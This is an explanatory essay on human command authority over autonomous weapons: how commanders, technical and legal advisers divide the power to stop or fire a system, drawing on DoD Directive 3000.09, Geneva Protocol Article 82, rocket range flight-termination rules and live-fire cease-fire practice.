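# Human command authority over autonomous military systems and the role of technical advisers

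## Command, advice and control of autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably already met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first version of the directive in 2012, explains in *Noteworthy* (2023) that the Aegis combat system on U.S. Navy ships and the U.S. Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can both run at varying levels of autonomy.

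Armed forces place every autonomous weapon under a commander, who holds command authority, the lawful power to give orders to forces and decide on the use of force. The commander seldom knows the machine's software well, and the engineers and testers who do usually have no authority to give orders. This gap causes little trouble in routine operation, but it matters when a weapon behaves unexpectedly and someone has to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether to stop it. Forces therefore have to settle how technical advisers relate to the commander, and which emergency steps a commander should approve beforehand so that a person or the machine can take them at once.

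### Command and control

Military doctrine distinguishes command from control, although soldiers and civilians tend to treat "command and control" as a single phrase. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". It defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of others not normally under the commander, together with responsibility for putting orders into effect. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) similarly defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation towards a mission, and control as the authority to employ forces to achieve it. Air Force doctrine reserves "control" for authority and classes directing aircraft from a radar plane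 as battle management, although airmen often call that work "control".

Engineers use "control" to mean the practical ability to steer a machine, change its settings or switch it off. A contractor's technician at the console may have a great deal of control in this sense but none in the military sense, while the reverse may be true of a commander in a distant headquarters. People who argue over who "controls" an autonomous weapon are often using the word in these two senses.

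Advice is part of control. In Australian doctrine, a commander's staff supply the right information at the right time, and information flows upwards and sideways as well as down. The legal authority to direct forces distinguishes commanders from every other appointment. A staff officer who understands a system far better than the commander can therefore inform and warn, but cannot give orders unless the commander has delegated some authority.

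Commanders commonly authorise subordinates, including members of their staff, to decide and act in their name in specified areas, but the Australian Defence Force still holds the commander accountable for what happens "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". Otherwise, a commander could avoid responsibility by handing the riskiest decisions to someone junior. The Australian text illustrates the rule with a 2017 raid in Yemen in which American forces lost a serviceman and an aircraft and caused between four and 12 civilian casualties. The head of U.S. Central Command, who had not been on the ground, testified publicly that he was responsible for the mission. This accountability is broader than command responsibility, a commander's legal liability for subordinates' crimes, which requires a culpable failure by the commander.

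The U.S. Air Force applies the same principle to operations in which distant units lose contact with headquarters. Subordinates act on the authority of their superior, who keeps responsibility and the power to change the mission's purpose. Planners can also write "conditions-based authorities" into an approved plan. These are powers, often short-lived, that a subordinate may use when stated conditions arise. According to the doctrine, subordinates with too little authority may be tempted to exceed it, while giving them too much may produce chaotic, uncoordinated operations. The Air Force designed these authorities for subordinate commanders, not technicians or software, but a plan that names a condition, a person and a permitted act is close to what an emergency stop order would need.

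### The people around a system

The commander holds command authority over the unit that uses the autonomous weapon. The operator activates, supervises and deactivates the weapon under the commander's orders. A technical adviser explains to the commander how the system behaves and what its limits are, but has no command authority. A legal adviser tells the commander whether a planned use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. Testers and the manufacturer do most of their work before the weapon reaches the unit, though both may have staff available afterwards.

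Testers have no command authority, but they influence the commander because their results establish the system's limits, the conditions within which there is good reason to trust the weapon. The directive requires the heads of the major U.S. commands to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. A commander who uses a weapon beyond those limits departs from policy even if no tester objects. Because the limits can shift after delivery as software changes and enemies adapt, the directive calls for monitoring to show when a system needs new tests.

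It is less certain that this monitoring happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the U.S. Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was only ten of more than 300 projects, not all ten are weapons, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. There is clearer evidence of a staff shortage. Advice to commanders depends on people who know the systems and the rules for them, but the office that helps teach the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

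The manufacturer often knows the system best, but it also has a commercial interest in how the system is described. Just Security observes that defence contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even if those terms are less clear to the personnel who use them. For example, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final decision on every target. A commander who had read only the sales material would misunderstand how crews operate the weapon.

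Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to commanders, operators, testers, lawyers and many senior officials. It creates one advisory body, a working group that supports the senior officials who review new weapons. It does not provide for technical advisers to field commanders or give such advisers the power to stop anything.

### Definitions and design duties in Directive 3000.09

The 2023 directive replaced the version of 2012, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered a further update. The 2023 text sorts weapons by what the operator does:

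- An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles belong here, since a person picks the target and the missile finds its own way to it.

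The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that autonomous, supervised autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are informally described as having a human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop. A weapon's technical sophistication does not determine its category. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but crews run it as a semi-autonomous weapon because its design and operating procedure require a person's consent. The people in charge of a weapon therefore partly decide whether it is autonomous, so a commander needs to know what mode it is in as well as its model.

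The U.S. Department of Defense uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model.

Three of the directive's design duties bear directly on emergencies. The best known is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that reading, a commander might exercise the required judgment well before the first shot, by choosing the target type, the area and the hours of operation. American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.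 As a result, an operator cannot use the phrase to determine, in the middle of an incident, whether the level of judgment has become too low.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, engineers should also build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

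Finally, a weapon must complete an engagement within a period, an area and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The geographic limit was added in 2023, and Scharre concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and space. He also notes that the 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, whereas the 2023 text asks for "sufficient confidence" that they will.

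The directive's standard of safety is also a matter of degree. Minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The drafters expressly rejected a standard of lowest possible risk, since a weapon could meet it by never firing. The directive therefore allows for some unexpected behaviour. It requires a means of deactivating the weapon and operators trained to use it, but leaves open whether an operator must ask the commander first and whether anyone other than the commander may order the deactivation.

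### Five sources of unexpected behaviour

Behaviour is unexpected if neither the commander nor the operator anticipated it and the test record gave no reason to expect it, whether or not anything is broken. The directive's definition of "failure" lists many possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Sorting the possible causes into five groups helps a commander who has to respond. The examples below are hypothetical.

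A **malfunction** occurs when a part or a piece of code does not work as its makers designed it, as when a coding error causes a gun to keep tracking an aircraft after the operator has cancelled the engagement.

An autonomous weapon can work as built but be used in conditions so different from those of its tests that the results are a poor guide to its performance. For example, a target recogniser trained and tested in desert terrain might classify a farm vehicle under a tarpaulin as a rocket launcher when a unit uses it in a snowbound valley.

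An enemy can deceive an autonomous system by feeding it false information. For example, counterfeit satellite signals could draw an armed patrol boat out of its permitted area while the operator's display still shows it inside.

A crew can misunderstand a weapon that is working properly. For example, an operator may believe that it is in a mode that waits for consent, when the previous shift left it in one that does not.

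An autonomous weapon can follow its instructions correctly into a situation that the people who gave them did not foresee. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks, which scatters to find cover before the swarm arrives. If the software allows the drones to search the area for the individual tanks, they will do so without any malfunction, even though the commander approved a strike on a formation and may not want a hunt for single vehicles.

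Different causes of odd behaviour in an autonomous weapon can look the same to its commander, and the knowledge needed to tell them apart is spread among different people. An engineer with the system's logs may recognise a coding error, a tester knows whether anyone ever tried the recogniser in snow, and an intelligence officer may have heard that the enemy is broadcasting false signals. If the problem is a confused crew, a technician would waste time searching the machine for a defect, and it would help more to ask which mode the weapon is in.

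The case of the scattered tanks is different because a technical answer does not settle it. An adviser can report that the drones are doing what their design permits, but the commander has to decide whether the purpose of the strike still calls for it. The directive partly covers this with a separate term, "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and which can happen even when the weapon works perfectly.

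The directive also calls for testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" before a weapon enters service, and for developers to show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. These measures reduce the number of surprises but are little help in the minutes after one begins, when the only options are steps already prepared.

### Stopping actions and defensive fire

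Those prepared steps are protective actions, emergency measures approved in advance that a named person or the machine may take at once to prevent harm. They come in two kinds. A stopping action pauses, disarms, recalls or shuts down a system. Defensive fire uses force against an incoming threat, as when a ship's guns fire at a missile a few seconds from impact. The reasons for approving the two are quite different, although both are fast and rest on prior approval.

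The case for approving a stopping action in advance is that stopping withdraws force, and a mistaken stop can often be undone. If a technician halts a surveillance patrol over a false alarm, the unit loses some time and restarts it. But a crew that shuts down an air-defence battery during a raid exposes everyone the battery was protecting. When nothing is attacking, the person who stops the machine needs only good reason to think something is wrong with it, and a technical adviser may be well placed to judge that.

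A mistake in defensive fire can kill, and it cannot be undone. The argument for approving such fire in advance is that an incoming missile may leave no time to consult anyone. Knowledge of the machine is not enough to justify firing, because someone must also have judged what is approaching, whether the rules of engagement permit attacking it, and who else might be in the same airspace. A force could consistently allow a technician to stop a weapon but not to fire one. It could also let a machine shoot down rockets on its own but require an officer's consent to switch it off.

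The U.S. Department of Defense ordinarily requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform or a staffed installation against attacks that are time-critical or threaten to overwhelm it by numbers. The exemption covers only materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles, vehicles and aircraft, but an aircraft may have a crew, possibly a friendly one. The exemption only removes a layer of procurement review. Permission to fire must still come from the commander and the rules of engagement.

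The 2023 revision widened this exemption. Scharre notes that the 2012 text required people to be in the same place as a supervised defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition for networked defence of installations. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without limiting them to local defence against urgent or massed attacks. An operator who supervises such a weapon from elsewhere depends on a communications link to stop it, and an enemy may be jamming that link when the weapon is most likely to go wrong.

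### Four views of who decides

There are four main views of how to divide these powers. Under the first, the commander makes every decision, including the decision to stop, and technical staff only advise. Under the second, technical staff have limited authority to order a stopping action without first asking the commander, because they may recognise a fault before anyone else does. Under the third, the commander decides before the operation which person or machine may take which protective action, and under what conditions. The fourth relies on limits built into the weapon or imposed on its use, such as bounds on its targets, area and running time, because its supporters doubt that anyone can reliably step in once the weapon is active.

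## The view that the commander alone decides and technical staff only advise

On this view, a technical adviser who notices something wrong with an autonomous weapon tells the commander at once, recommends a response and waits for an order, even if the response is only to stop the weapon.

### The case for a single decision-maker

Supporters of this view argue that only the commander sees enough of the battle to judge how stopping a weapon would affect it. Suppose six armed uncrewed boats are screening a convoy, and an engineer notices that one boat's navigation unit is drifting. From what she can see on her console, recalling the boat seems sensible. But the commander may know that another ship heard a submarine on that side of the convoy an hour ago, and that the boat's sonar matters more than its exact position. He could disarm the boat and keep it in the screen, an option the engineer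 might not have considered.

Judging whether an attack is lawful also takes more than knowledge of the machine. Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, lists the information needed in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon needs sufficient information about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the intended target, the environment and the context, such as whether civilians are nearby. A technical adviser knows a great deal about performance but may know very little about the target or the civilians.

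Supporters also appeal to democratic accountability. Elected governments control their armed forces through the chain of command, in which each commander answers to a superior. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Task Force Headquarters* (2018) makes the commander of a joint task force, which combines units from several services for a mission, "ultimately responsible" to the authority that set it up. An engineer holds no command in that chain, and a contractor's engineer answers to a company. If an engineer's stop order exposes the convoy and a ship sinks, the commander must answer for a decision he did not make.

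One objection to this view is that the commander may be unreachable. The Joint Chiefs have the commander establish a succession of command, and a deputy can take over if the commander is incapacitated or unavailable. The power to decide then passes to another officer with command authority, so a technician does not have to make the decision. This works when the commander is absent for hours but helps less when the absence lasts only seconds.

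Work comes close to the full view. He holds that the decision to begin any sequence of actions that may kill must be "the sole province of human intent and judgment", under a responsible chain of command. He does not ask anyone to supervise every later step, since he thinks a commander can exercise the necessary judgment when deciding to launch the attack. But he requires commanders to take appropriate action if they obtain evidence that a weapon may not be performing as expected. Technical advisers are among the people who would bring them that evidence.

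Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the U.S. National Defense University, share the premise but do not go as far. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they want armed forces to reinforce the expectation that "human judgment defines command authority under all conditions". But in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they would let "field supervisors" override a system and halt outputs that diverge from lawful engagement, while operational commanders set the mission's parameters.

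Military doctrine also supports the premise better than the strict conclusion, because commanders can delegate. Someone who holds the strict view needs a further reason for never delegating the decision to stop a system to a technical adviser. The adviser's ignorance of the mission is only a partial reason, since a good briefing could reduce it. Accountability is a stronger reason, because even a well-briefed engineer remains outside the chain of command, but it is weaker if the commander chose to delegate the decision and agreed to answer for the result.

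### Advice and orders in staff doctrine

American joint doctrine gives the staff work to do for the commander rather than powers of their own. A task force headquarters usually has numbered directorates, such as J-2 for intelligence, J-3 for operations and J-6 for communications. Their staff recommend content for the commander's intent, inform the commander's decisions and help carry out and assess operations. The chief of staff coordinates and directs the directorates' work but represents the commander only "when authorized", and so has no independent power to order a unit to cease fire.

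A technical adviser's place on the staff is less clear. The chapter on special and personal staff in the Joint Chiefs' manual has sections on the lawyer, the surgeon, the chaplain and the safety officer, among others, but none on an adviser for autonomous weapons. A commander who wanted one would probably put the adviser in operations or communications. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that information tends to stay inside directorates and recommend working groups that cut across them. These groups are useful in planning but cannot meet within the four minutes for which a warning may matter.

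The British armed forces have described the relationship between commander and adviser in more detail, though for legal rather than technical advisers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) calls for legal advisers with the moral courage to give unwelcome advice. They must speak out when necessary, and others should encourage them to. The commander should respect the adviser as the expert, but "decisions are a matter for the commander". NATO similarly treats advisers as part of the headquarters staff. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) covers the commander's authorities under command and control, and puts "principal" and "functional" advisors in an annex on joint headquarters.

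### The legal adviser under Article 82

The lawyer is the closest existing model for a technical adviser, because both have expert knowledge that the commander lacks and can warn the commander but not give orders. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to provide such lawyers. The four Conventions of 1949 had no equivalent. In *Role of legal advisers in armed forces*, Draper (2010) credits Canadian experts with introducing the idea during the preparatory work of the early 1970s.

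Article 82 requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol and what to teach the troops about them. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, describes this as a firm obligation with some flexibility about where and when to meet it. States used to place lawyers mainly at the headquarters of divisions or larger formations, but increasingly post them to brigades and sometimes to smaller units that act independently. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the duty is now part of customary law, so it binds even states that have not joined the treaty, in both international and civil wars.

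Article 82 places this duty on the state and does not oblige a commander to consult a lawyer before each attack or to follow the advice. The ICRC and Dinstein both stress that legal advisers do not replace commanders, but Dinstein notes that in Israel lawyers can in practice veto a commander's decision. He calls this unique but accepts that a state may give its lawyers more power if it wishes. The purely advisory role is therefore a choice that other states have made, and the treaty allows them to choose differently.

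The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* describes the daily work of military lawyers in the headquarters from which a commander plans and directs air attacks. They review proposed targets, tactics and weapons while planners are still drafting the next day's orders. Reviewing "dynamic" targets is much harder because they appear too late for that process. For these, the lawyer considers whether the data are good enough to identify the target, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement permit the strike, what protects friendly forces, and whether the right person has approved it. The Air Force wants this advice immediately, so it expects lawyers to anticipate likely problems. The decision to strike still "rests with the commander".

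Suppose a lawyer believes a building is a clinic and the commander believes it is a weapons store. The UK Ministry of Defence expects the lawyer to advise robustly against an option that may be illegal, suggest any lawful alternatives and record the advice. The commander, the lawyer and the policy adviser can decide whether to consult the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which is further up the operational chain, and the ministry's own lawyers. The lawyer can also raise concerns with the head of their own service's legal branch, but none of these steps gives the lawyer power to suspend the attack.

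Dinstein argues that if a court convicts a commander of a war crime, the commander's refusal to follow legal advice counts as an aggravating circumstance in sentencing. A commander who overrules a lawyer and turns out to be right has committed no crime by doing so.

Technical advisers, like lawyers, are removed from command, but the two roles differ in several ways. The law binds the commander whether or not a lawyer is present. A technical warning usually gives a probability, and a commander under attack may sensibly accept a one-in-ten chance that a weapon will malfunction. Legal advice can also be uncertain, but a commander may never knowingly choose an unlawful attack because the odds look acceptable.

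Commanders also know some of the law of armed conflict before a lawyer advises them, since treaties require states to teach it to their forces. Dinstein expects even senior commanders to have only sketchy knowledge of it, but that is enough to follow an argument about whether a building is a military target. No comparable treaty duty requires states to teach commanders how a target recogniser fails.

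Time is a bigger problem. The Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry into the 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting rather than spend crucial time with lawyers. Dinstein replies that forces attach lawyers to the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions are routine, and not to small units under fire. His reply is persuasive about lawyers, but it does not apply to technical advisers, because a machine may malfunction in a small unit under fire and headquarters may hear about it only after the damage is done.

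Military lawyers also have institutional support. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-84, Legal Support* re-emphasises their ability to give commanders independent advice without interference. Directive 3000.09 gives technical advisers in the field no such protection.

### What technical advice should contain

An adviser who tells the commander everything may be of little use. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research on information overload in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse, and concludes that staff should condense what they send to a decision-maker. The British similarly tell lawyers to give succinct advice that the commander can readily use.

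For a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, useful advice has five parts: what the adviser observed, which of the system's limits it touches, how sure the adviser is, what the commander can do, and how long remains to choose. A message about a hypothetical anti-drone gun at an airfield might read:

> Gun 2 has tracked two of our own returning drones as hostile since 14:10 but has not fired. We never tested it against this drone model. I am fairly sure it will misidentify our drones again, though I have only two cases, and it could fire next time. You can make it wait for operator consent, shut it down or leave it alone. Requiring consent adds about five seconds to each shot. Shutting it down leaves only Gun 1 to cover the north side. I recommend requiring consent. The next drone returns at 14:22, so I need your decision by 14:20.

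The adviser separates what she saw, the gun tracking two drones, from her inference that it will do so again. The commander can then accept her observation and still doubt her conclusion, perhaps because someone else knows that both drones came back with faulty identification equipment. She also mentions testing, which explains why the gun's good record so far offers little comfort. "Fairly sure" would be too vague if she didn't also say how much evidence she has, but an exact percentage based on two cases would mislead.

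She leaves out the probable software fault, because knowing it would not change the choice before 14:20. She includes the drawbacks of each option, which she needs some help to identify. An engineer may know that operator consent adds five seconds, but an operations officer has to say which guns cover the north side.

Commanders can make such messages easier to write by saying beforehand what they need to know. American forces call these items the commander's critical information requirements. They could include any case in which a weapon tracks a friendly aircraft as hostile. But the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) reports that across several recent exercises, staff processes often failed to provide the information commanders needed to make decisions.

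### Whether the commander really decides

Critics can object that a commander who cannot assess the advice only appears to decide. In the airfield example, the engineer chose which facts to report, described the options and recommended one. If the commander has no way to question any of this and always agrees, the engineer in effect commands the gun, even though the commander signs off and takes the blame.

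Annett and Giordano describe a similar effect when software prepares the options. Its framing starts to shape what people perceive before they deliberate, and they consider a narrower range of choices. Their test of meaningful involvement is a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. A human adviser can narrow the commander's choices in the same way. If the adviser relies on diagnostic software, the commander may receive the software's framing second-hand, with the adviser's confidence added to it.

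Supporters of the view cannot easily dismiss this objection, because it follows from their own standards. Work requires anyone who authorises the use of these weapons to have sufficient information about their expected performance, and wants training that helps commanders understand a system's functions and limits. A commander who merely repeats the engineer's recommendation does not meet that requirement, even if they hold the right rank.

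Supporters can answer that commanders have always depended on experts whose work they could not check. An admiral can act on a weather forecast without understanding atmospheric physics, because he only has to judge what a storm would do to the fleet. The commander at the airfield can decide whether losing five seconds per shot is acceptable without reading code. He can also test the advice by asking the engineer what else could explain the two trackings, what happens if she is wrong, and whether she has seen this fault before.

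The answer works less well when the commander has nothing left to weigh after hearing the adviser. If the gun is already firing at a friendly aircraft and no enemy is near, the commander has no competing military need to consider. Asking for consent then preserves the form of command but delays stopping the gun, which is the only sensible act. The objection is therefore strongest in obvious emergencies, although an engineer at a console may wrongly believe that no enemy is near.

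Four reforms could make the commander's decision more genuine. The simplest is to give technical advisers direct access to the commander, as some forces already do for lawyers. The UK Ministry of Defence places the operational legal adviser in the command group and considers real influence on the commander more important than the adviser's formal staff division. It also insists that lawyers see the information they need, since without it their advice "is likely to be wrong". At a higher level, the U.S. Air Force's *Legal Support* gives the service's two most senior lawyers a right of direct access to its civilian and military heads. A technical adviser with similar access could warn the commander before several staff officers had softened the message. The adviser would also learn of operational facts, such as the submarine, that make the obvious technical remedy a bad idea.

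British practice is to record legal advice, in a notebook if necessary, as part of the audit trail. A dissent record would go further by noting when and why the commander rejected the advice. Annett and Giordano propose a continuous archive of the system's actions, the sequence of decisions and the operators' inputs, which could also include rejected advice. A record can change what people do before a weapon is used, though it cannot stop the weapon itself. Dinstein observes that commanders usually prefer a brief pause for legal advice to the risk of a long prosecution later. However, a written record could also make advisers defensive. An engineer who fears blame may log a warning about every minor anomaly, and the commander may stop reading them.

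A separate technical reporting line would let the adviser take a concern to someone other than the commander. The ICRC describes two arrangements for lawyers. Some states put them exclusively under the commander of their unit or headquarters, while others keep them under that commander but give the defence ministry's legal department overall direction. Under the second arrangement, a technical adviser might also report to the organisation that tested the weapon. Its staff could say whether another unit had seen the same fault and protect an adviser whose commander resented bad news. They could not overrule the commander, and contacting them takes time and a working communications link. For a contractor's engineer, the separate line would probably lead to the company, so the arrangement would need safeguards against the company's commercial interest.

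Training is the only one of the four that directly improves the commander's ability to assess what the adviser says. U.S. Army doctrine, quoted by Matei and Reed, already calls for "tactically and technically competent commanders, staffs, and subordinates". Annett and Giordano want operators to gain technical fluency and the mental discipline to notice how AI shapes their perception. A commander could learn a good deal from an afternoon in which an adviser gives ten warnings, three of them false, and has to defend each one. The adviser would learn what the commander asks about and how much detail he can absorb under pressure. This practice would help them use the ten minutes between a warning and the next returning drone, but it would not give them time to talk if the gun had already begun to fire.

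## The view that technical staff should hold a limited power to stop a system

Supporters of this view would give a technical adviser stop authority, the power to order a system stopped without first asking the commander. The adviser could use it only in a few agreed situations, and it would not include the power to fire the weapon, choose its targets or decide how the mission continues.

### Why advice may arrive too late

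Suppose an armed drone flying at 50 metres a second turns out of its permitted area towards a village. If the engineer needs 40 seconds to reach the commander, explain the fault and get an order, the drone travels two kilometres before the order arrives. If she can order the drone to circle after four seconds and report afterwards, it travels 200 metres before she intervenes.

Communication also tends to get worse in an emergency. For *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*, Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) studied the safety staff at NASA's launch site in Virginia and visited three military ranges for comparison. Communication protocols seemed to be a problem at all of them. Staff at Vandenberg in California considered their training robust but still reported trouble when a launch did not go to plan. Since these crews can rehearse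 for a single scheduled event, a headquarters in the field is unlikely to do better.

A commander's stake in the mission can also bias their judgment. One who has promised to destroy a bridge by dawn may honestly read an ambiguous warning as a false alarm. An engineer outside the mission has less stake in continuing. But she may be too cautious, because people will blame her for an accident she failed to prevent and seldom for a battle lost through her caution. Supporters therefore have a better case for a narrow power to stop the system under conditions set out in writing than for general discretion.

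This view has no obvious advocate among writers on autonomous weapons in combat. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets conditions for meaningful human control, but it applies them to "a commander or operator" and not to separate technical staff. Annett and Giordano come closer, since they would let field supervisors override a system, but a supervisor need not be an engineer. Most of the argument extends practices from rocket launches, live-fire training and naval engineering, where people already stop dangerous equipment under agreed rules or decide when to suspend automatic stops.

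### The officer who can destroy a rocket

The U.S. Space Force's Space Systems Command, which runs the launch ranges at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, gives the mission flight control officer the power to end a rocket's flight by radio command. The officer is the "sole decision-making authority" and does not have to consult the range commander first (Space Systems Command, 2022).

Under Space Systems Command's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (2022), the range's safety office and the organisation launching the rocket work out in advance the criteria for ending a flight. The operations side of the range supplies certified officers to apply them. The range commander has overall authority for public safety and approves the mission rules, personally or through a delegate.

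Under the simplest rule, the officer may end the flight if valid tracking data show that the rocket's estimated impact point will cross a "destruct line" on a map. Computers continuously estimate this point, which is where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. Safety staff draw the lines far enough from protected areas that debris from a rocket destroyed at the line should not reach those areas.

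Other rules leave more to judgment. The officer may act if a rocket has crossed no line but flies so erratically that it poses an unacceptable risk, or if nobody knows how it is performing and it could still break the safety limits. Analysts also calculate how soon the rocket could endanger people if it flew in the worst possible direction. If no sensor has found it by then, the officer may destroy it without evidence that it is off course. An armed force could adapt this rule to a drone that stops reporting its position. If the nearest village is six kilometres away and the drone flies at 50 metres a second, the adviser has at most two minutes to find it before ordering it to land.

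The flight safety officer does not work for the mission. SpaceX lists the chief engineer, mission manager and launch director in its launch control organisation as company staff, but the flight safety officer as a member of the launch range. At Wallops, a glass wall separates the safety room from mission control. The mission team does not control the decision to terminate a flight, but it supplies information for it. Under NASA's *GSFC-STD-8009 Tailoring Matrix* (2023), the team must help evaluate flight data for termination when the safety office requires it.

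This precedent is an imperfect match for a technical adviser. The flight control officer at the Space Force ranges comes from operations and is certified for the job, but is not the engineer who knows the rocket best. Technical specialists write the rules and supply the data. An armed force that copied the arrangement closely would train a dedicated safety officer rather than give the manufacturer's technician a stop switch.

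A power to stop the system would also need enough staff to exercise it. By 2018, managers at Wallops had removed the assistant flight safety officer from the safety console because they needed people for launches elsewhere, and the range safety officer had taken over the work. Managers expected launches to rise from about five a year to nearly 20 by 2020. An adviser who has stop authority and several other jobs may not be watching the right screen when a weapon goes off course.

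Officers do use this power. When a SpaceX rocket carrying a Dragon capsule broke up 159 seconds after launch, officers sent destruct commands 70 seconds later in case any remaining parts endangered people, according to RocketSTEM's *Behind the scenes of launch control*. That decision was relatively easy because there was no longer a mission to save. The decision is much harder when a rocket is wobbling but might recover, and Null and colleagues note that safety staff often have only seconds to make it.

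Some rockets do not need a system for aborting the flight. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires operators to protect areas they do not control from high-consequence accidents. Under its regulation, published in the eCFR, an operator can do this by being able to abort the flight, or by showing either that the consequences of an accident would be low enough or that the rocket is sufficiently reliable. By the same reasoning, a small unarmed drone over empty sea might not need anyone standing by to stop it.

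### The switch to automatic termination

Launch ranges have been moving the decision to terminate a rocket's flight from people to software. In 2000, a National Research Council panel studied whether an autonomous termination system based on satellite navigation would be feasible and worth the cost. In such a system, the rocket carries the termination rules on board and ends its own flight if it breaks them.

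Safety staff at Space Systems Command put the mission rules and termination criteria into data files for the rocket. A government representative monitors the system until liftoff and can ask the launch team to hold the countdown. After liftoff, people watch mainly to report what happened and send help. Their displays can usually lag by up to five seconds, whereas an officer deciding whether to destroy the rocket generally needs data less than a quarter of a second old.

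Cost, as well as speed, favors automatic systems. General Stephen Purdy, who commanded the Cape Canaveral range, estimated that a launch with a human-commanded system needs about 16 range systems and one with an automatic system about five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Null and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force had ordered its two major ranges to switch to automatic systems by 2022. The magazine later gave the deadline as 2025. The order did not apply to Wallops because it is a NASA range.

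This change weakens the case for giving the power to a human adviser. If engineers can express a danger as a position, a speed or a time, software can react faster than an officer and has no stake in the mission. But an experienced officer's sense that a flight looks wrong is much harder to put into a data file. A human with stop authority is most useful for surprises nobody wrote a rule for, and a narrow trigger may not cover those.

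### Cease-fires in live-fire training

Armies give many more people the power to stop firing during live-ammunition training. In U.S. Army machine-gun training, anyone who notices an unsafe condition should call a cease-fire immediately, and firing resumes only when the officer in charge directs it. Under Fort Moore MWR's *Range Rules*, written for a recreational range on an Army base, anyone can also call a cease-fire, and all firing stops at once while everyone waits for the range safety officer.

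Anyone on a firing range can call a ceasefire, whatever their rank or technical knowledge, and the call may turn out to be wrong. A mistaken call interrupts practice for a few minutes, while staying silent could get someone in front of the firing line killed. Destroying a rocket is expensive and irreversible, so the Space Force gives that power to one trained officer. A commander could similarly let anyone in the control room pause an autonomous weapon's practice flight, but let only one named adviser bring down an armed drone in the field.

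### Battle short

Naval equipment often has interlocks, which automatically cut the power when, for example, a computer overheats. Some computers also have a horn to warn of the heat. A "battle short" switch bypasses the interlocks. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a U.S. Navy training text, explains that the switch keeps an overheating computer running, which a crew usually needs only in battle. The switch is there because the crew may lose the ship if a combat computer shuts down during a missile attack to protect its circuits.

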